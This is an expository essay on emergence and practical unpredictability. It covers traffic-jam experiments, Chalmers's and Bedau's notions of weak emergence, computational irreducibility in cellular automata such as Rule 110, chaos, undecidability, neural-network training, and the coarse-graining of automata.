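# Emergence, practical unpredictability and the engineering of intelligent systems

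## What does it mean to call a property emergent?

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that none of its parts has alone and that arises from how the parts interact. Philosophers were already arguing about emergence in the 1920s, and scientists now use the word for whirlpools, ant colonies, market crashes and minds. A local rule determines how one part changes in response to its neighbours or inputs. People mostly use the word "emergent" when the local rules look simple but the behaviour of the whole does not.

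Traffic jams are an everyday example, and they can form without an accident or roadworks. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) reproduced such a jam in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, using 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres round. They asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 km/h and follow the car ahead safely. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but small differences in spacing grew, and after about three minutes a jam of five cars had formed. The jam travelled backward round the track, although no car did, at roughly 20 km/h, the speed at which jams move on real highways. Cars left the front as others joined the back, so the jam stayed the same size while the cars in it changed.

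### Strong and weak emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent when those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. His example of weak emergence is the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells, each of which updates by a fixed rule that depends only on its neighbours). Someone who read the rule would probably not expect gliders, but with enough patience could deduce them from the rule and the starting grid. A traffic jam is weakly emergent in the same sense.

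Strong emergence would be a much bigger discovery than weak emergence, because physics would need extra fundamental laws to cover facts that do not follow from the complete physical facts. That would undermine the view that simple laws underlie everything, which weak emergence supports. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew everything physical about brains still could not deduce what seeing red is like, and that a world physically identical to ours but without any experience seems logically coherent. Many philosophers reject these arguments. Chalmers expects that an ideal reasoner who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the rest, including the facts of chemistry, biology and economics.

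Whether a property is unexpected depends on who is observing it. Chalmers had already accepted this in *Thoughts on emergence* (1990), a post to an internet newsgroup, where he called emergence a psychological property that depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. Emergence in this sense is hard to measure because surprise wears off. A person who has watched one glider expects the next. The philosopher Mark Bedau later gave weak emergence a stricter meaning that does not depend on surprise. In his sense, a weakly emergent property is reducible in principle, but one can derive it only by simulating the system, or nearly so. From here on, "weak emergence" has this stricter meaning.

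### Fixed, explained, predicted

People arguing about emergence often conflate three questions: whether the parts determine the property, whether anyone can explain it from the parts afterwards, and whether anyone could have predicted it beforehand. Each question has a different answer for the traffic jam.

A property is reducible in principle when the parts, their rules and their starting state fix it entirely, whether or not anyone can do the calculation. A traffic jam is reducible in one sense because a complete record of where every car was at every moment already contains the jam. A stricter test starts from only the local rules and the starting state. Simulated traffic meets this test, since a computer produces the jam from nothing else. Real traffic plausibly meets it too, but nobody has checked, and "the parts" would have to include the drivers' attention and reflexes as well as the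 cars. Chalmers notes that some high-level facts could follow from all the low-level facts but not from the low-level laws and starting conditions. He knows of no compelling evidence that this happens outside consciousness, though he regards measurement in quantum mechanics as the most interesting candidate.

Traffic jams can be explained well after the fact. Each driver adjusts speed in response to the car in front, and speed and spacing always fluctuate slightly. When cars are sparse, the fluctuations die away. Above a critical density, they grow until a driver has to stop, and the stop-and-go pattern then sustains itself. Sugiyama and colleagues explain this using only cars, gaps and reactions. A bottleneck such as a tunnel or an on-ramp matters because it pushes the density over the threshold, and having enough cars on their circular track had the same effect.

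Whether a jam is predictable depends on what one wants to predict about it. Sugiyama's group had simulated jams of this kind for years, and they used a mathematical model to choose a density at which smooth flow should break down, so they predicted that a jam would form. They did not predict which driver would stop first or when, which would have required knowing about fluctuations too small for anyone to notice at the start. Those details were practically unpredictable, meaning that nobody could obtain them in advance with the knowledge, time and computing power available.

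*Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger experiment, in which between 10 and 40 identical cars drove round a 314-metre circle inside a baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars or fewer and jammed with 28 or more. Between 28 and 30 cars, though, both kinds of flow occurred at the same density, so even an exact count of the cars did not predict which one a driver would meet. On the first day, speeds did not fluctuate more as the track filled up, apparently because the student drivers were extremely cautious, and the researchers left that day's main sessions out of their analysis. This makes the experiment weaker evidence for a precise threshold. It also illustrates a general difficulty with prediction, since a slight mistake about the local rule can lead to a large mistake about the whole.

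People can also predict something without being able to explain it. Highway records show that free flow gives way to congestion at about 25 cars per kilometre, and the figure is nearly the same on different highways. Someone who knew that figure could forecast jams for years while believing that an accident caused every one. But the forecasts would fail on an unfamiliar road. The same figure would put the threshold for the stadium circle at about 8 cars, which is too low. Tadaki and colleagues could explain the difference. Their cars moved at about 40 km/h rather than 120, and a car travelling a third as fast needs roughly a third of the gap.

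### Goertzel's definition

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defined an unpredictable emergent phenomenon as a behaviour of a whole system that we know can in principle be predicted from the behaviour of the parts, but that is "extremely computationally difficult" to predict in practice (quoted in Wilson, 2005, *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*). He wrote this in September 2005, during a mailing list dispute about how to build general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains.

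Goertzel's definition answers two of the three questions. The parts determine the behaviour, and calculating it in advance is impractical. The definition leaves open whether anyone could explain the behaviour afterwards. Difficulty of calculation is also a better criterion than surprise, because a calculation does not get easier as the observer gets used to the result. It does get easier when computers get faster or somebody finds a shortcut, and "extremely" sets no threshold, so a behaviour can stop counting as emergent without changing. Goertzel also distinguished emergence from randomness, pointing out that programs can show emergence whether or not they use chance. Wilson, who was arguing against him, agreed, but added that programs that use chance seem more likely to show it in practice.

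### Does the word explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had taken part in the same mailing-list arguments, thought that people were using the word "emergent" to avoid thinking. In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky (2007) compared emergence to vitalism, the discarded theory that a special force animates living things. He observed that the usual definition fits everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent is about as helpful as saying that it is not a quark. He objected mainly to the sentence "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!", arguing that a person who accepts it can make no new predictions about minds but feels that the question has been dealt with. As a test, he proposed deleting "emergent" from the sentence, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether anything is lost.

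Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model with working parts, as when a chemist derives the behaviour of molecules from a theory of how atoms interact.

The usual reply is that the word is meant to classify a phenomenon, not explain it. In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, DragonGod (2017) compared "emergent" with "recursive", which describes a procedure that solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of it. Knowing that quicksort, a standard sorting method, is recursive isn't enough to write it, but it narrows the search in a way that calling it "magical" would not. DragonGod also claimed that emergence can be tested. If consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, then no single neuron is conscious to any degree, so finding a conscious neuron would show that consciousness is not emergent.

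That last argument is weak, since hardly anyone expected to find a conscious neuron. A commenter under DragonGod's post added that weighing more than a kilogram is also a property that a brain has and its neurons lack. Chalmers noted the same problem in 1990, remarking that on such a broad definition filing cabinets and decks of cards have many emergent properties. Requiring the property to arise from interaction helps somewhat. Goertzel's version excludes far more, including the combined weight of the 22 cars, which no single car has but anyone can calculate by addition.

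The comparison with "recursive" is more convincing, as traffic shows. Someone who calls a traffic jam emergent is denying that it needs a bottleneck. Many people believed that jams did need one, and Sugiyama and colleagues could test this by removing the bottleneck. Yudkowsky therefore overstated his case when he claimed that the word never yields a new prediction, because it can when it contradicts an explanation that people actually hold. But the critical density and the reason the jam moves backward came from a model of drivers reacting to the car in front, which is the kind of "emerges from" explanation that Yudkowsky accepts.

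His complaint has more force with intelligence, because people so often called it emergent without giving a model of how it emerges. Nearly twenty years earlier, the computer designer Danny Hillis (1988) had written that if intelligence emerged from randomly connected neurons as snowflakes emerge from water molecules, one might build a thinking machine simply by hooking together a large enough network of artificial neurons. He called this "a seductive idea". Someone who tried to build the machine this way would still not know how large to make the network, how to wire it, or what rule each neuron should follow.

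### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a large formula built out of small, nearly identical pieces called units or artificial neurons. Each unit follows a local rule. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. The input might be the brightness of every dot in a photograph, and the output might be a probability for each animal the photograph could show. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next piece of text.

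The weights, which engineers usually take to include the added constants, determine what the network computes. For example, a network might have two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. One unit computes a + b. Another computes a + b − 1, with negative results set to zero. The output unit subtracts twice the second result from the first. This network gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, which no single unit of this kind can do. Changing one weight, so that the output unit subtracts the second result only once, makes the network give 1 whenever at least one input is 1. A person can set the weights of a network this small by hand. Large language models have billions of weights, which a training process sets automatically.

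Hyperparameters are the numbers that people choose before training starts. They include the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. They can determine whether a network can learn a task at all. For example, if the small network above had one unit in the middle instead of two, no choice of weights would let it do its first task. Engineers often choose hyperparameters by training several networks with different values and keeping the one that performs best.

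Gradient descent is the standard method for setting the weights. It uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Training typically starts from random weights. The computer then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight w becomes w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w), where η is the learning rate. Suppose a network has a single weight and predicts w × 2, the right answer is 6, and the loss is the square of the error. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. A learning rate of 0.05 moves w to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76, and further steps bring w close to 3, the correct value. A learning rate of 0.3 would move w to 5.8 and raise the loss to 31.36, and each further step would raise it more. Real training repeats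 this procedure many thousands of times, on small batches of examples, for all the weights at once.

The people who build a network in this way choose its structure, data and loss, but do not specify what it will be able to do. In 1990, Chalmers used such networks as one of his core examples of emergence, and suggested that interesting properties are emergent when they were not among the designer's goals. By that standard, an ability that appears during training without anyone having aimed for it is emergent, while a low loss is not, because the designers were aiming for it.

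## How can a system be reducible to its parts and still be unpredictable?

The parts of a system can determine everything it will do, yet people may still be unable to predict it. Sometimes the prediction takes too much computation. Sometimes a tiny error about the starting state grows until the forecast is useless. For certain questions, no general method of calculating the answer exists, and very often the predictor doesn't know enough about the parts. Real systems usually combine several of these problems, but the problems have different remedies. For example, a faster computer can make a long calculation practical, but it won't help someone who has the wrong rule.

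### The cost of computation

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life around 1970. Anyone can know its rule and starting state exactly, so the only obstacle to predicting it is the amount of computation required. The game is a cellular automaton on a square grid. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell comes alive in the next generation if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies.

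The R-pentomino is a starting pattern of five live cells: a column of three, with one cell to the left of the middle and another to the right of the top. In the first generation, the centre cell dies because it has four live neighbours, and two empty corners come alive because they have three each, leaving six live cells. By generation 100 the pattern contains five blocks (two-by-two squares that never change if nothing touches them), a glider and some unstable debris. By generation 150 there are two gliders but only three blocks. The pattern keeps changing irregularly until generation 1,103, when it settles into 116 live cells. After that it is predictable indefinitely, because six gliders are flying away and everything else either stays still or flips between two shapes.

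Nobody knows how to get the number 1,103 from the rule and the five cells except by running the game. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, used the R-pentomino to illustrate his definition. He calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the local rule and the external conditions "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule over and over. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later affects the system from outside. The position of a lone glider is not weakly emergent, because it can be calculated without simulation. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four generations, so after a million generations it will be 250,000 cells further along the diagonal.

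*Strengthening Weak Emergence* considers the objection that this definition only describes what we happen not to know. Bedau's definition requires that no shorter derivation exists, not merely that nobody has found one, so even a being with perfect knowledge and enormous speed would have to simulate a weakly emergent system. But nobody has proved that the R-pentomino meets this requirement, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove it for a single pattern, since a program that prints "1,103" gives the answer at once. Bedau could reply that printing a stored answer is not deriving it. Mathematicians avoid the problem by asking for a method that works on every starting pattern, because no program can store infinitely many answers.

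The physicist Stephen Wolfram similarly claimed that a large class of systems is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their future states with substantially less work than running them step by step. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) quotes Wolfram's statement that prediction takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself", and objects that Wolfram neither explains what counts as a step nor proves the claim.

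Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Wolfram worked with automata that consist of a single row of cells, each 0 or 1. A rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 such rules. In the best known, Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). A cell's value ten steps ahead depends on 21 cells, so a table with 2²¹ entries, about two million, would let a computer jump ten steps at a time. The word "substantially" in the definition has to exclude modest speedups like this one.

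Some rules have shortcuts that skip many steps. Rule 90 sets a cell to 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 when exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start, so its value can be computed from those two cells without running the steps in between. Yet Tabatabaei Ghomi lists Rule 90 among the rules that produce random patterns, so a complicated appearance is poor evidence that a system is computationally irreducible.

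### What the Rule 110 proofs show

Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with the right starting row and unlimited time and space, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. He encoded a program and its data in a central pattern and two others that repeat forever, one on each side. To use the output, a person also has to read it back out of the cells, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) supplies the decoding details that Cook left out.

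Because Rule 110 is universal, a general method for predicting all of its long-term behaviour would also predict what any program does, and no such method exists. Its next thousand steps may still be easy to predict. In Cook's original construction, the number of steps Rule 110 needed to simulate a program could grow exponentially with the length of the program's run, so a run of 100 steps might have taken something like 2¹⁰⁰ steps of Rule 110. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 might then have meant working out only about log t steps of the program, which is easy.

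Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, closed this gap by showing that Rule 110 can run any program with only a polynomial slowdown, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the running time. They concluded that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. *Small universal Turing machines* (Neary, 2008) defines the prediction problem as deciding, from a starting row, a cell and a number t, whether that cell is 1 after t steps. Simulation takes a number of operations proportional to t², so the problem is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. A P-complete problem is one of the hardest in P, because anyone who had a very fast parallel method for it could convert that method into one for every other problem in the class. "Very fast" means that, with a polynomial number of processors working at once, the running time grows only as a power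 of log t. For a million steps, (log₂ t)² is about 400.

An automaton called Life Without Death shows how such proofs can work. A cell comes alive when exactly three neighbours are alive, as in the Game of Life, but it never dies. Griffeath and Moore (2018), in *Life Without Death is P-complete*, used "ladders", regular structures that grow in a straight line, as the wires of a circuit. A ladder's presence stands for "true" and its absence for "false". With the right timing, ladder a stops if it runs into ladder b, so a gets through only if b is absent. That collision computes "a and not b", and enough copies of it can perform any logical operation. A starting pattern can therefore encode any circuit, with the output appearing later in a single cell. Predicting that cell is at least as hard as evaluating the circuit, and nobody knows a general way to evaluate circuits much faster than level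 by level.

Nobody knows whether a very fast parallel method could predict Rule 110. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P have no such method, a conjecture written P ≠ NC, but it remains unproved. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) therefore makes its conclusion about Rule 110 conditional on the conjecture. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, omits the condition and claims that finding a cell's state requires simulating each step "in sequence, without shortcuts". This overstates the result. Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out only very fast parallel methods. A table that advances the system ten steps at a time would still be possible, and so would a parallel method whose running time grew as the square root of t, the number of steps.

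The theorem is also about the worst case. If the conjecture holds, no very fast method works for every starting row, but the rows used in the proof are elaborately constructed. For instance, Cook's proof of universality needs the repeating patterns on either side. Neary notes that when a row is all 0s outside a finite region, a computer can always decide whether one given pattern will ever turn into another.

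People can still predict a system that has no shortcut if they can simulate it faster than it runs. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, makes this point with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents of two types live on a grid and move if more than, say, 70% of their neighbours belong to the other type. Although these preferences are mild, the agents end up in separate neighbourhoods, and a computer can show this long before it would happen in a real town. Bedau suggested that some people might not count this as prediction. Lohse replies that most predictions of complex systems from models of this kind would then not count either, which seems a serious drawback of defining prediction so narrowly.

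A weakly emergent property can still be quite predictable. The computation needed to simulate it makes it practically unpredictable only when it takes too long or needs too much hardware. In the Game of Life, the state of one cell after t generations can depend on the initial state of every cell within t places of it, and working it out directly takes about 4t³/3 cell updates. For 1,103 generations that is about 1.8 billion updates, which a modern computer can easily do. But simulating ten times as many generations takes about a thousand times as many updates.

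### Sensitivity to the starting state

A system can be easy to calculate and still be impossible to forecast far ahead. One such system starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). If x starts at 0.3, the first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. The table compares this sequence with one that starts from 0.301.

| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 | Difference |
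|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.6202 | 0.5768 |

By the tenth step, knowing one sequence doesn't help in guessing the other. Each step multiplies a small error in x by the absolute value of 4 − 8x. That factor is close to 4 when x is near 0 or 1 and close to 0 when x is near one half, so errors sometimes shrink, but on average they double at each step.

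A change of variable shows where the doubling comes from. Write x as sin²(πa), where a lies between 0 and 1. Then 4x(1 − x) equals sin²(2πa), so each step doubles a. We can drop any whole number that results, because sin²(πa) repeats every time a increases by 1. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step discards the leading digit of a. Someone who knows a to 50 binary digits, or about 15 decimal places, has no known digits left after 50 steps. By then, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁵ has grown to 10⁻¹⁵ × 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1, which is roughly the whole range from 0 to 1.

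Better measurement helps very little. Ten more decimal places make the starting value ten billion times more accurate, but they add only about 33 binary digits, and so about 33 more steps of prediction. Rounding inside the computer has the same effect as a measurement error. Ordinary computers, as Tabatabaei Ghomi notes, store numbers to between seven and sixteen decimal digits, so after fifty-odd steps the computed numbers no longer follow the true sequence, even if the starting value was exact.

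This unpredictability does not come from computational irreducibility, because the formula sin²(2ⁿπa) gives the value of x after n steps without computing the steps in between. The formula doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know the digits of a. Bedau treats chaos, the usual name for this kind of sensitivity, as one source of weak emergence, but this chaotic map fails his test because nobody needs to simulate it.

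Sensitivity to the starting state matters only when the predictor is unsure of that state. Life Without Death is extremely sensitive too. Griffeath and Moore report that, for any finite starting pattern, there is one addition of at most 28 cells that makes the pattern grow forever and another that makes it stop growing. A person who can see the whole grid knows exactly which addition is there, but nobody watching a physical system, such as the cars on Sugiyama's circular track, knows its state exactly.

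### Questions that no method can answer

Some questions about the future have no general method of solution, even with perfect information and unlimited time. The best-known example comes out of Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Suppose a procedure could tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that runs this procedure on the program's own text, stops if the answer is that it will run forever, and runs forever if the answer is that it will stop. Either answer is wrong, so no such procedure can exist. Computer scientists call this the halting problem and describe such questions as undecidable.

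If a system can run any computer program, some questions about its behavior are undecidable. Griffeath and Moore studied Life Without Death on an infinite grid, with a finite pattern set in a repeating background. They showed how to build a computer into the pattern so that the whole grid eventually freezes if the computer's program stops, and never freezes if it doesn't. A method that could always tell whether the grid will freeze would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. Someone who keeps watching a grid that is going to freeze will eventually see it happen, but if the grid is not going to freeze, they may never find out.

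The question has to make sense for the system. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the example of whether Rule 110 will halt, but Rule 110 has no state that counts as halting. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives an undecidable question that does make sense for Rule 110: given the middle part of the starting row, will a particular structure, labelled F, ever appear?

Physics has similar results. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved one for the spectral gap, the energy a quantum material needs to leave its lowest state. They showed that, for infinite two-dimensional lattices of particles that interact only with their neighbours, no general algorithm can decide from a description of the interaction whether the material has a gap.

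All these theorems depend on something infinite, so they don't apply directly to real machines. For any finite lattice, a large enough computer could calculate the energies. A Game of Life grid of 10 by 10 cells, with its opposite edges joined, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. It must repeat a state within that many generations, and after that it cycles, so running it until it repeats would answer any question about its entire future. In the worst case, at a billion generations a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. Most patterns on such a small grid would settle far sooner, but the example shows that in a finite machine a known method would reach the answer, and the obstacle is again computing time.

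Undecidability also implies little about any particular case. No single method works for every program, but as Tabatabaei Ghomi points out, different methods might each work for a broad class of programs. Setting a time limit makes the question decidable. For example, anyone with enough computing power can check whether a finite pattern on an otherwise empty grid will freeze within a million generations.

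### Missing knowledge of the parts

The most common obstacle to prediction is not knowing what the parts are or how they behave. Two local rules can agree on everything observed so far and then diverge. Rule 238 is identical to Rule 110 except that a 1 with a 1 on each side stays 1 instead of becoming 0. Starting from a single 1, both rules produce two 1s after one step and three after two. At the third step, Rule 110 gives 1101, while Rule 238 gives 1111. Rule 238 goes on to produce a solid block of 1s that grows by one cell per step, which is easy to predict, while Rule 110 is computationally universal. An observer who has seen only the first two steps cannot know which pattern will follow, and more computing power would not help.

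In the stadium experiment, a forecaster with an excellent model of ordinary drivers and unlimited computing power would still have been wrong about how the cautious student drivers' speeds fluctuated on the first day.

Unlike undecidability, missing knowledge can be temporary. According to Lohse, the unpredictability of weakly emergent social phenomena depends on people's current knowledge and methods, so research can reduce it, at least in principle. He adds that social scientists hope only to forecast roughly, and with some probability, how a social system will develop, not exactly what a group will do on a given day.

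In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim expected all emergent phenomena to stop looking emergent once scientists had the right theories. Tabatabaei Ghomi observes that many phenomena in biology and economics still look emergent despite great progress in the more fundamental sciences. Computational irreducibility seemed to explain this, because scientific progress can't find a shortcut for predicting a system's behavior if none exists.

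### Does irreducibility guarantee unpredictability?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that an irreducible process can still have shortcuts, whatever one takes irreducibility to mean. If it means that the halting problem applies, it excludes only a method that works in all cases. If it means that no formula gives the outcome directly, there may still be a faster way to calculate it. For example, a population of bacteria that starts with one and doubles every generation has 2ⁿ members after n generations. Someone who didn't know this formula could still double the total each generation instead of adding the new bacteria one at a time. For 20 generations, that takes 20 steps rather than 1,048,575 additions.

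Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye give a more careful definition, which compares how running times grow. Roughly, a process is irreducible if no other method's running time grows more slowly, and if every other method has to pass through approximations of the same intermediate states. But growth rates only describe the long run. Two methods with the same growth rate can differ in speed by a factor of a hundred, and a method with a worse growth rate can be faster on short runs. Someone who only needs a prediction for next week may therefore get it well before an "irreducible" process reaches that point.

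Others have suggested that predicting an irreducible process is an NP-hard problem, like finding the shortest route through many towns. Computer scientists know of no efficient way to solve such problems exactly, but they often find good approximate answers quickly, and in one experiment an amoeba did too. Approximation can also help with automata, because merging neighbouring cells into larger ones, a form of coarse-graining, sometimes turns an irreducible rule into a predictable one.

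Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only by the highest standards: in every case, over unlimited time, or with perfect precision. If defenders of irreducibility insist on those standards, nearly everything in nature is unpredictable, including the swing of a real pendulum, since every measurement has some error and no forecast reaches infinitely far. Calling something emergent would then tell us almost nothing. If they relax the standards, a pinball machine might be irreducible even though a very good forecaster could predict the ball's position closely enough for any practical purpose, so irreducibility would no longer guarantee unpredictability.

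Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument relies on the idea that predictions can be better or worse, not just right or wrong. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened. With two possible outcomes, it runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. He imagines two forecasters who each call six rainy days out of ten correctly. One is 60% confident every day and scores 0.48. The other is 90% confident and scores 0.66, which is worse than the 0.5 that anyone could get by saying "50%" every day. Somebody has to choose the score at which the weather counts as unpredictable.

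Bedau later answered that emergence also comes in degrees. The philosopher Paul Hovda tried to measure emergence by how much simulation a derivation requires, but found that the amount depends on the formal language and on how one counts the steps. Philippe Huneman proposed instead that interesting cases of emergence are irreducible in detail but show stable patterns on a larger scale. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that the irreducibility half of this proposal still relies on perfect precision, so it cannot distinguish one natural phenomenon from another.

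The dilemma defeats the blanket claim that irreducible systems are unpredictable, but more specific claims can survive it. Exact prediction is a sensible standard for a digital system. Anyone can work out in their head exactly where a glider will be after a million generations, but nobody knows how to get the R-pentomino's exact state after a thousand generations without simulating it. Some patterns are therefore more predictable than others even when the standard is exact prediction. The same is true of computer programs, whose states are also exact.

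A loose standard doesn't always make prediction easy either. Whether a pattern in Life Without Death will keep growing forever is about as rough a question as one can ask, yet Griffeath and Moore showed that answering it is at least as hard as evaluating a circuit. They let the ladder carrying the circuit's output grow without limit and stopped all the others, so the pattern grows forever if the output is true and stops growing if it is false. A single collision inside the circuit can therefore determine whether the whole pattern keeps growing, and a forecaster who ignored such details would be guessing. This result is also about the worst case, and forecasters might do well on typical patterns. It needed its own proof because it doesn't simply follow from the difficulty of predicting individual cells.

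A claim that something is unpredictable therefore has to specify the quantity being predicted, the accuracy required, and the information, time and computing power available to the predictor. Goertzel's phrase "extremely computationally difficult" specifies none of these. The map 4x(1 − x) shows how much they matter. Nobody who knows the starting value to only 15 decimal places can predict x after 60 steps, even to within a tenth. With 30 decimal places and equally precise arithmetic, they could predict it to about eleven decimal places. For almost every starting value, x is below one quarter a third of the time in the long run, so a forecaster can predict that proportion without measuring anything.

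## When can the whole be predicted without simulating every part?

An office full of air contains about 10²⁷ molecules, and according to *Prediction* (2010) the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Nobody could follow them all, but people can still predict the pressure of a gas quite accurately from the formula PV = NkT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k a constant. For example, heating a sealed, rigid tank of gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%. Pressure is emergent in the broad sense, because no single molecule has a pressure. But as the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in *Emergent Properties* (2025), people can explain it entirely from the molecules and predict it well in advance.

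Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with a smaller one that keeps only some large-scale quantities. It works for gases partly because irregularities cancel out. If each of 10²⁷ molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a room, the number in one half will typically differ from its expected value by about one part in 30 trillion.

### The condition for success

Averages are enough to predict the whole only if the large-scale quantities determine their own future, closely enough for the purpose at hand, without the discarded detail. In the Game of Life, the number of live cells in one generation does not determine the number in the next. A two-by-two block and a straight row of four both have four live cells, but one generation later the block still has four and the row has six.

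When a description of a system predicts poorly, forecasters can often fix it by including more information. The position of a thrown ball doesn't determine where it will be a second later, but its position and velocity together nearly do. Shalizi and Moore (2025), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, describe a general procedure in which observers start with variables they can measure and care about, then add others until the current values predict the future as well as the whole past record would. Observers choose the starting variables, and the system's behaviour determines which others they need. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, pressure, volume and temperature are enough.

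To be useful, a coarse-graining must also keep information that somebody wants. Otherwise, a forecaster could pass the test by lumping every possible state of a system into one and correctly predicting that the system will still be in that state tomorrow.

### Coarse-graining cellular automata

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether computationally irreducible systems could have predictable coarse versions. They published their first results in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and a fuller study in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They studied the 256 rules for a single row of cells, the family that includes Rule 110.

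Israeli and Goldenfeld's method divides the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with a single coarse cell, using a table called a projection. The coarse cells follow their own rule. Running the original rule for N steps and then applying the projection must give exactly the same row as applying the projection first and running the coarse rule for one step. In symbols, P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a)) for every starting row a, where f is the original rule, g the coarse rule and P the projection. The method uses N steps because an influence can travel at most N cells in that time, so a block's new contents depend only on the previous contents of that block and the blocks on either side. Israeli and Goldenfeld excluded projections that give every block the same value.

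Rule 128 makes a cell 1 exactly when the cell and both its neighbours are 1. Suppose the blocks are pairs, and a pair gets the coarse value 1 if it is 11 and 0 otherwise. After two steps, a cell is 1 exactly when all five cells within two places of it were 1 at the start, so both cells of a pair are 1 exactly when that pair and the pairs on either side were all 11. The coarse values therefore also follow Rule 128, with one coarse step for every two original steps. For example, two steps turn 00 11 11 11 11 11 00 into 00 00 11 11 11 00 00, and one coarse step turns 0111110 into 0011100.

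Other projections fail. Suppose a pair becomes 1 if it contains at least one 1, and 0 otherwise. Then 11 11 11 and 01 01 01 both become 111. But after two steps the middle pair is 11 in one case and 00 in the other, so its coarse value would have to be both 1 and 0. No coarse rule can give two different results for the same coarse row.

Rule 128 is easy to predict. Rule 146, which makes a cell 1 when the cell and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes, wrote 1 for 111 and 0 for everything else, and again got Rule 128. This works because three 1s in a row can appear only where there were five in a row one step earlier. Long runs of 1s therefore never form, and existing ones lose a cell from each end at every step. A run of 101 shrinks to a single 1 after 50 steps, whatever the surrounding cells are. The coarse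 version omits all other detail, some of which can strongly affect individual cells. Changing a few cells inside a block can cause differences that spread without limit, but the coarse rows stay identical as long as the change leaves the block's coarse value the same.

Some coarse versions are easy to interpret. Rule 184 is a crude model of one-lane traffic, in which each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. This gave an exact rule with three values, in which jams appear as regions of full pairs.

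Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. They did not know whether these rules have no coarse version or whether their computers were too slow to find one. Trying every two-valued projection for blocks of seven cells would take about 10²⁸ years at a millisecond each. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, found a way to discard most candidates early and completed the search on a laptop. They discovered 56 new coarse-grainings between the 256 rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but found none for the 16 exceptions. Nobody knows how to prove that a rule has no coarse version at any block size.

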